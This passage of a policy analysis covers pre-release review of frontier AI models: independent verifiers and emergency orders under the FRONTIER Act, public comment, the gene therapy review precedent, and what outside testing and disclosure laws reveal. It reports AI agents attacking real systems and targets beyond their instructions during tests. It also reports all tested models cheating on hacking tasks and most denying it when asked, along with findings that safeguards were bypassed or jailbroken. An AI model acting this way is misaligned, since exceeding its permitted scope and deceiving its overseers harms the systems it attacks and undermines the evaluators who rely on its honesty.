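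The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as products. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether it considers the response adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

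None of this requires developers to wait for an IVO's verdict before releasing a model. Large developers must register before developing or operating a frontier model, but registration only requires them to name their owners and contacts and pay a fee. The bill sets fines for withholding access or reports, but none specifically for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. Later regulations could make some corrective action compulsory.

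The case for auditing the company is strongest for dangers that arise before release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An IVO inside the company might have noticed beforehand that the test was poorly contained.

The size thresholds, however, leave a large gap. A developer needs an IVO only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would be exempt, no matter how capable its models were. A company that gives its weights away could be in this position. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if more efficient methods made it possible to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law.

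Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition should encourage better testing methods, but a verifier that needs customers may also be tempted to go easy on them. The government could revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Victims of a catastrophe generally could not sue the verifier, though, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

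The scheme needs expert officials as well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who would carry it out, a new under secretary of commerce. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs. Opponents who doubt that the government has the staff to review models should doubt this plan too, though licensing a few auditors takes fewer people than testing every model.

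### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop a model, but only in an emergency. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

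A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination, though the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. These limits resemble the safeguards in *Freedman*, except that the developer has to start the challenge. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model.

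The order would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised directives better than a permit law that left officials' other powers in place. But officials could still cite other grounds, such as those behind the export controls on Fable 5.

The weakness of any emergency power is that someone has to notice the danger first. Suppose an IVO reports in January and the developer finishes a much more capable model in March. The IVO may examine it before the launch, and the government may order an extra assessment. If neither does, the model can go on sale tested only by its developer. The secretary could withdraw a hosted model after the first signs of trouble but could not recall published weights.

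Supporters can reply that an IVO with year-round access is more likely to spot a problem than a government tester who gets the model for 30 days. That may well be true when the problem is a company's general carelessness. But to find a new ability that appears only in the latest model, somebody has to test that model, and the bill does not require an outsider to do so before release.

Employees are often the first to see a problem. The bill would let anyone report a safety incident confidentially, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes it for dropping an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, without which an employee could lose their job after reporting a danger. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also pointed to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft does protect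 them.

Another emergency bill shows that definitions can easily exclude the incident that prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

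### The November revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The text was still unavailable ten days later. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Politico, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, it would also widen the duty to report safety incidents and require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and have it audited.

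None of the reported changes would make federal review a condition of release, so in that respect the bill is still consistent with the case against requiring a permit. The extra audits even strengthen its main idea, since a company could spend months using a model to build its successor before releasing either one.

The revision is a serious loss for opponents who also want a single set of national rules. A state could require its own review before release, and a federal law that sets only a minimum might leave that requirement in place. A developer selling nationwide might then have to meet the strictest state's rules. Obernolte, whose party has pushed for national rules, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

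## Public comment before a release and what it has achieved elsewhere

In the schemes described so far, the developer, officials or licensed auditors judge a new model. Public comment would let anyone else submit evidence and objections before the release decision. A government could combine it with advisory or binding review, and a company could run a comment period on its own.

### Why ask outsiders?

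Outsiders know about uses that a reviewer may never think of. Government testers concentrate on hacking and weapons. An engineer at a small water company might know that its pumps run on software nobody can update before next year, and a school counselor might know what pupils already ask chatbots at night. Either could point out that the developer tested for the wrong thing without understanding how a model works. In a 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI repeated its earlier statement that even extensive testing can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. OpenAI concluded that developers must learn from real use. Comment before a release would therefore help mainly with harms that somebody can foresee.

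Having to answer objections in public may also improve the decision. A developer can dismiss an objection in a private meeting by saying that it has looked into the matter, but a written answer that critics will read has to give the findings. US agencies already have a similar duty to respond to substantive comments before issuing a final rule, as *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) explains, and a court can review whether they ignored the record.

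The last argument for public comment is fairness, since the public would bear much of the risk from a dangerous model without having chosen it. A comment period would let people state their views, though it would not give them a vote on the release. But commenters are rarely representative of the public. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that regulated companies and other business interests often dominate the substantive comments on US rules, and that many rules draw no comments at all from individual citizens or groups representing them. Public comment is therefore easier to justify as a way to collect information than as a form of democracy.

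### Who has proposed it?

Few people, if any, seem to have proposed a comment period for individual AI releases, and most who want more openness ask for other measures. De Mooy wants the government to choose from a fixed list of outcomes for each model, give written reasons tied to published standards, and tell the public promptly when it restricts a release. These steps would help outsiders criticize a decision after officials have made it. The coalition that asked the White House to publish its framework also wanted to see the general rules.

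*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that developers report each frontier model to a national database before public deployment. A registry would give the government advance notice of a model but would not by itself give the public a chance to object.

One likely reason for the lack of proposals is that supporters of openness are still asking for more basic things, since people can't comment usefully on a review whose criteria, timing and results are secret.

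### How a comment period on one model could run

US comment periods on regulations generally last 30 to 90 days. That is too long for companies that may have another model ready within months. Two weeks of comment inside a 30-day review would be more realistic. It might work like this:

1. On day 1, the developer gives the reviewer the model and publishes a draft system card, which also names the groups that will get access.
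2. Until day 14, anyone may post comments on a public website.
3. By day 18, the reviewer picks out the comments that raise new and serious points and sends them to the developer as written questions.
4. By day 25, the developer publishes its answers.
5. By day 30, the reviewer finishes its report, taking the answers into account, and the release goes ahead or not under whatever rule the law sets.

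The amount of work the scheme creates depends on the third step. Opponents could overwhelm a developer that had to answer every comment, but a developer allowed to choose might skip the awkward ones. Having the reviewer choose which comments the developer must answer avoids both problems. However, CAISI has a small budget and would struggle to sort thousands of comments and test a model in the same month.

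Developers also keep changing a model until launch. Some changes would show the scheme working, such as a fix for a weakness that a commenter had pointed out. But if the company gave the model control of users' computers on day 20 of the comment period, earlier comments would be about a different product. The law would need a rule for which changes restart the comment period, and the rule would have to exempt safety fixes, or companies might delay them to avoid waiting another month.

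### Commenting on a model that nobody can try

People commenting on a proposed regulation can read all of it, whereas a draft system card gives them only the developer's description of its model. They may notice that the company ran no tests in Spanish, or tried only one kind of attack on a safeguard, but they can't find out what the model would do. Amazon's researchers could find a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards because they had access to the model, and they would not have found it by reading the system card.

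One answer is to give selected researchers early access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, made a similar suggestion in its 2024 *Recommendations*, urging the government to help independent researchers, as well as its own testers, get access to certain closed models. The researchers would need to be free to publish without the company's consent, or their findings would not reach other commenters.

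Choosing the researchers would be contentious. A developer might pick friendly ones, and De Mooy expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access under the government's unpublished selection process. Publishing the criteria and filling some places by lottery would help. But every extra account makes a leak more likely. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners.

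The reviewer could also run tests that commenters propose. A group of nurses could submit 50 questions about drug doses, and the reviewer would publish how many the model got wrong. The model would stay on secure computers. But a fixed list of questions finds fewer problems than a tester who can follow up on an odd answer, and somebody would have to choose which proposals to use.

A more practical option for open-weight models is that the developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for a month, take comments from anyone who had tried it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. This would let the public test the model while the company could still withdraw it. Official testers would still have to check whether the safeguards can be removed by retraining, since people can't retrain a hosted model the way they can one they have downloaded.

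### Would publication help attackers?

If a draft system card described a strong new hacking ability, criminals and foreign spies would learn which model was worth stealing. They could use some details immediately, such as an unpatched software flaw the model had found or a way around safeguards that other models share. Stating only what the model can do would help them less, because outsiders can't use the model yet. It would also give defenders time to prepare. For example, US officials called in the heads of the largest banks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

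De Mooy would keep a review's specific technical findings classified, but not its existence, length or outcome. A draft system card could likewise disclose that a model had found serious flaws in two web browsers without identifying the flaws.

This would protect the secrets, but it would also remove the evidence that commenters need to check a finding about hacking or weapons. They could say whether the developer had looked for a danger, but not whether it had done so properly. They could contribute more on matters that need no secrecy, such as protection for children, performance in less common languages, or the effect on a hospital when a company replaces the model the hospital relies on. Most of the proposed reviews cover only extreme risks, where public comment would add least. A panel of experts with security clearances could read the full documents and publish a general opinion, but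 that would be expert review more than public comment.

### The 2024 consultation on open-weight models

The nearest precedent in AI is a US consultation about a whole class of models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights are widely available. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on February 21, contained about 40 questions and allowed five weeks for responses.

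Some questions were factual, such as how long open models take to match closed ones and whether anyone can regain control of weights already public. Others were about policy, such as whether websites that host models should refuse those that fail safety standards. NTIA told people to leave out confidential material because it would publish their comments.

NTIA received 332 written comments. In its report that July, it concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to track specific risks, set thresholds for each, and consider acting when a model crossed them. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and it wanted the test results made public as far as possible.

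NTIA's consultation shows that a five-week comment period on a technical AI question can attract hundreds of responses. It is weaker evidence that the responses changed NTIA's conclusions, because NTIA had not published a draft position against which to measure their effect. The task was also easier than judging a single release, because commenters could download and study many of the models they were discussing, no company was delaying a launch, and NTIA took about five months from its first questions to its recommendations.

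The government has not followed the advice on testing before release. The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and CAISI no longer publishes its results.

### Do comments change US regulations?

The effect of comments is easier to study when an agency publishes a draft rule and later a final one, because researchers can compare the two texts. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording but to significantly fewer of the requests for substantive changes.

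*DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision on the same subject. Agencies adopted the comment's phrasing in the final rule in 13.8% of pairs, met the concern in their own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the rest, the comment and the provision shared only a topic. The sample included only provisions that were new or changed from the draft, so the true rate of influence is probably lower.

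When an agency makes a change that matches a comment, it might have made that change anyway. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched them with some 70,000 comments. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The overall gap may exist because controversial rules attract both more comments and more revision. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

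An agency can also answer a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in response. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. An AI developer required to answer comments might likewise have lawyers write careful replies and still launch the model as planned.

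### Whose comments count?

Businesses have often had the most influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed over 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. *Comments That Count* (2026) found that letters from public companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about its corporate governance rules were more likely than other letters to be cited and to lead to material changes. Most of these changes favored company managers.

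The quality of comments also seems to matter. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC between 2010 and 2022. The agency responded more to better comments, but it was no more responsive to committee chairs or majority-party members than to other members.

Much of the evidence in public comments on AI comes from outside industry. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 AI-related rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This supports the argument that a comment period would bring out information that companies don't volunteer. But Tran and colleagues did not test whether officials used the evidence.

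Business influence would also take a different form in comments on a model. The companies an agency regulates are often the main critics of its proposed rules, but the best-informed critics of a proposed OpenAI release would work for OpenAI's rivals. An engineer at Google could quickly spot a weak test in OpenAI's system card, and would have a commercial reason to exaggerate its importance. A reviewer should therefore require commenters to disclose their employers, and judge their arguments on the evidence.

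### Mass and machine-written comments

Most people who comment on AI policy write very little. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much substance. Individuals had sent about 80% of the excluded comments. The researchers also removed near-identical letters from organized campaigns, because earlier work had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

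*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a similar divide. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests send enormous submissions that seem intended to fill the record for later lawsuits. Campaigns might still work indirectly, by getting politicians involved. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions do better when they mobilize more members of Congress. But public-interest groups run most of the campaigns, while the members who get involved side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

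A release by a large AI company could attract far more comments than an ordinary regulation. The company could add a button to its chatbot that lets millions of users send a message of support, and its opponents could organize their own campaign. Language models make such campaigns easier to run and harder to detect. The filter that Tran and colleagues used looks for identical or nearly identical text, but a language model can give each of 10,000 comments its own wording and personal story.

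Reviewers can reduce this problem by counting arguments instead of comments, so that ten thousand versions of the same point carry no more weight than one. Software can help sort the comments, since Fan and Yao found that a language model matched comments to the right obligations about as well as human readers did.

False evidence is harder to deal with. Someone could use a language model to write a detailed report of a hospital accident that never happened, and checking it might take a reviewer several days of a two-week period. Requiring commenters to prove their identity would discourage this but also deter employees who want to warn the public without losing their jobs. The reviewer could let those employees give their names in confidence.

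### Public review of gene therapy trials

American medicine has decades of experience reviewing individual proposals in public. In 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) founded the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to advise on research that combines DNA from different sources. The committee later held public reviews of proposed trials of gene therapy, which puts genetic material into patients' cells to treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials in private.

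The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) describes how the review worked by 2013. Within 15 days of receiving a plan, the committee told the researcher whether it had selected the plan for public discussion. Members then sent written questions, which the researcher had to answer before the meeting. At the meeting, which was public and webcast, the researcher gave a short presentation and took more questions. The committee sent its conclusions to the researcher and to the local boards that had to approve the trial, and all its correspondence with the researcher went into the public record. Its advice was not binding, but the FDA and the local boards took it into account.

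In the early years, a trial could not start without the committee's approval. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* (Rosenberg, 2021) describes how the first trial went ahead. The committee split in October 1988 and approved the trial in December. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, and the first patient received treatment in May 1989. According to the Institute of Medicine, the researchers had themselves delayed approval by hesitating to hand over safety data, because they feared they could no longer publish it in a journal. AI companies would have commercial reasons to hesitate too. Some might also avoid the process, as one American researcher avoided the committee's oversight in 1980 by carrying out a gene transfer experiment in Italy and Israel.

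James Wilson, a gene therapy researcher who made ten presentations to the committee with his collaborators, thought the process was worthwhile. In *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, he recalls patients and their families testifying about the diseases under discussion. He also valued the access to safety data that the FDA by law could not disclose. Many trials used the same kinds of virus to carry genes into cells, so a report of liver damage in one trial could warn researchers planning another. AI models also share methods, so a weakness in one may well exist in others.

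Wilson objected mainly to having two bodies review the same trial. The committee's public advice often conflicted with the FDA's confidential advice, and researchers had no easy way to reconcile them, which delayed trials. An AI developer could face the same problem if commenters demanded one safeguard while classified testers asked for another that the company was not allowed to mention.

As gene therapy became more familiar, the share of trials that NIH put through public review fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. NIH proposed abolishing its review committee in 1996, but the public objected, so NIH kept the committee as an adviser and took away its power to approve trials.

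An expert panel then recommended reserving public review for exceptional cases. In Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), the panel reasoned that scientists now understood the risks better and that other bodies could handle ordinary trials. It would have kept public review mainly for trials that those bodies could not assess adequately and that also met one of these conditions:

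- The trial used new genetic material or a new delivery method in people for the first time.
- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model of unproven value.
- The treatment might be toxic in ways that were not widely known.

NIH adopted similar criteria in 2016, and by August 2018 only 3 of 275 trials had qualified. That month, the FDA and NIH proposed to end the overlap between their reviews (Mezher, 2018, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*). The committee stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019. A successor panel discussed new biotechnologies in general until the government closed it in 2025 (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). Gostin had chaired the panel that recommended cutting back the reviews, but he and Finch still want a permanent public forum for emerging biotechnologies. In 2019,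 Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, was glad to see routine reviews end, but he too wanted to keep the open discussion of new dangers, according to Young.

Public review of gene therapy became redundant largely because the FDA already had to clear every trial. No US agency has to clear a frontier model, so public review of AI would not duplicate an existing license, though it might if Congress created one. In either case, criteria like the panel's could limit the burden. Public review could cover a model with a new kind of dangerous ability, or the first model at a given level of capability to be released with freely available weights, but not a small update.

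The committee's record is better evidence for a public hearing before experts than for an open comment period. Most of its members had to have relevant scientific expertise, and they could question the researcher and demand data. The public could attend and speak but did not have to work out whether a virus was safe. A similar panel for AI could question a developer in public about its tests and let outsiders raise uses the company had missed, even if they had not tried the model.

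## What review reveals that companies would not have published

Both OpenAI's blueprint and the bills that would let a regulator block a release assume that outside testers will learn things the developer would not have told anyone. Testing this assumption means comparing outside reviews with what companies already publish, and with what a law could make them publish without review.

A disclosure is useful if it is new, specific, possible for outsiders to check, and early enough to affect a decision. Readers can't check a company's statement that "we found the cyber risk acceptable." If the company instead reports that the model took over a test network in three of ten attempts, and describes the network, other experts can repeat the test or explain what was wrong with it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argued to California's advisers on AI policy in 2025 that rating a model's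 risk "low" or "medium" is of little use without the scientific detail behind the rating. It also warned of "transparency-washing", meaning token disclosures.

A report published a week after a model's launch is too late to change the launch, but people outside the company can still use it, such as a hospital choosing between two models.

### What companies publish without being told to

A Stanford University group scores AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to CDT. It then fell over the year to December 2025. That month, CalMatters (2025) wrote that only 3 of the 13 companies in the latest study regularly reported incidents.

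Voluntary disclosure is unstable because companies have more to lose by publishing as their models improve. CDT notes that delaying a release to finish a safety report costs more when the model would earn more, and that describing a dangerous ability may damage the company's reputation. By March 2025, Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new public model. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organizations do not systematically list in their system cards the ways people could misuse their models.

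Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of agents that attacked real systems during tests. An outside report may therefore include findings that the company would have published anyway.

### Two Chinese models

CAISI's reports on two Chinese open-weight models present its own results beside each developer's. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released on June 16.

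| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer's results suggested | About as capable as US models released two months earlier | Coding ability between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| What CAISI found | About as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier | Well below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test |
| What only CAISI reported | Results on programming, reasoning and hacking tests that DeepSeek had left out | Hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and strength of safeguards |

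DeepSeek's choice of tests made its account misleading, though the numbers it reported seem to be accurate. CAISI repeated one of its science tests and got the same result. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A disclosure law that banned only false statements would not have revealed this gap.

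Private tests produce more trustworthy scores because a model can't have seen the answers during training, but outsiders can't rerun the tests and have to trust CAISI's report of the results. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to stay ahead. However, it chose its tests before it saw the DeepSeek results, which limited its freedom to pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

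Z.ai had published no test results on hacking, safeguards or the security of agents. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded.

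These findings were new and specific, but CAISI tested both models after their weights were public, too late to affect either release. The findings could still help a company decide whether to use one of the models.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but cites a stock market value from July 17, so CAISI finished it after officials told it in June to pause public reports. The pause evidently had exceptions or did not last. The GLM-5.2 assessment and CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking both concern Chinese models that were already public. CAISI has also tested unreleased models but has published only a small part of its work, so the best evidence on what American pre-release review finds is still secret.

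### American models

The UK AISI has published more about American models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before OpenAI released the model. The testers turned off Astra's cyber filters and told it to complete a hacking evaluation, while other AI models simulated the surroundings so that it couldn't harm anything real. Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

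The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that OpenAI's agents could do such things, but review revealed that the latest model did them more often than its predecessors. OpenAI could have run the same comparison and might have published it, so the disclosure can't be credited entirely to review. But an outsider would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to run it, because customers can't turn the filters off.

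The outside test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mattered because skeptics suspected the company of exaggerating when it announced that the model was dangerous, since a company can profit from making its product sound powerful. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided results from a body with nothing to sell. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI noted that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result might not carry over to a well-guarded company. By June there was enough public evidence for Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* to check Anthropic's claims.

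Independent testers sometimes disagree with American companies too. CDT cites a March 2025 case in which the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the same hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used and got substantially different results.

Outsiders can also test rival models under the same conditions, which is difficult for a company that has full access only to its own. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes British tests of five models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months. A government needs to know such trends to prepare its defenses, and it can't get them from one company's system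 card.

But such comparisons do not require a government reviewer. FAR.AI, a private research group, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each provided such help for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The results were at least as useful to the public as most government reports, but all four models were already on sale.

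### What California's disclosure law has produced

California has required frontier developers to publish safety information since January 1, 2026, without requiring any review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to post a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully report no outside involvement.

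A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains this information, so the law partly made an existing practice mandatory. The law's definition of deployment covers giving a model to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release limited to 50 business partners therefore seems to require a report, even if the public doesn't get the model until months later.

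The law's weakest point is that a company may publish its report at the same time as it releases the model. Customers can read the report before they sign up, but nobody outside the company has a chance to object before the launch.

The law also sets no standard for how much detail a report must contain, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill. Responses to a related California law on training data suggest how much the detail could vary when companies decide this for themselves. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Anthropic tried to address every item that law lists, while OpenAI posted a short document with general statements, such as that it uses synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

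Companies may redact their SB 53 documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign measures, lists public disclosure of a safety protocol, often in redacted form, as a recurring requirement.

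No official routinely checks the redactions or the rest of the report. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law yields "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

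Two disputes from February 2026 show the limits of publication alone. Gallagher describes both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that OpenAI's own framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards to stop it acting on its own contrary to its developers' intentions. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and argued that the wording was ambiguous. The critics could make their case only because OpenAI had published the framework and the report, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

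The other dispute concerned Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A February 12 update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Readers can't confirm this from published documents, but a reviewer with access to Google's systems could have checked it quickly. SB 53 offers little help, because developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial enough to require a new report.

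In the fall of 2026, California was still deciding how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence for better laws later, with companies disclosing what they do and government bodies checking it. But it leaves basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In practice, then, companies are disclosing more than the state is able to check.

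New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not yet required companies to publish anything. AEI defends such laws as the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* suggests judging SB 53 by the value of the information it produces. So far, SB 53 has made disclosure more regular and easier to enforce, but there is little sign that companies reveal much more than the most open ones already did.

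### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

The European Union relies more on private disclosure. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety framework and a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report describes the developer's risk assessment and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and it may leave out sensitive material, so the public may be unable to read most of what the regulator receives.

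California makes a similar choice for models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't get them through a records request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such reports cover the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards, and who oversees it. The paper says developers should weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information, and notes that some of it could go in a public system card.

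Private reports can include details that would help attackers if published, such as the exact wording that gets past a biology filter. But rivals and independent researchers never see them, so they can't point out what the company forgot to test. The European arrangement therefore depends heavily on the skill and number of the AI Office's staff. Outsiders also can't tell whether the private reports are more candid than public system cards, which makes the arrangement hard to evaluate.

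The regulator could compare the full report with the public version and certify that the public version is not misleading. This would take far less work than testing the model and would give readers some reason to trust a document with passages missing.

### How much do safety frameworks commit companies to?

A transparency report is only as informative as the safety framework behind it, which explains how the company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

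Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so an outsider can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

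These grades measure companies' written commitments, not their behavior, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score poorly. The grading involved judgment, and one member of the team, Siméon Campos, also led the work that supplied the criteria. AI is a young industry, so a low score against nuclear power standards is not surprising. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the scores themselves because it does not depend on a comparison with nuclear plants.

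Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. For 64% of the important changes, the company's own account of the revision would not have told a reader both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. Even if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure, 30% went unannounced.

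About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages could shift because an AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder. The finding that weakenings went unannounced more often is more reliable, since it held in seven of the eight revisions where he could compare the two.

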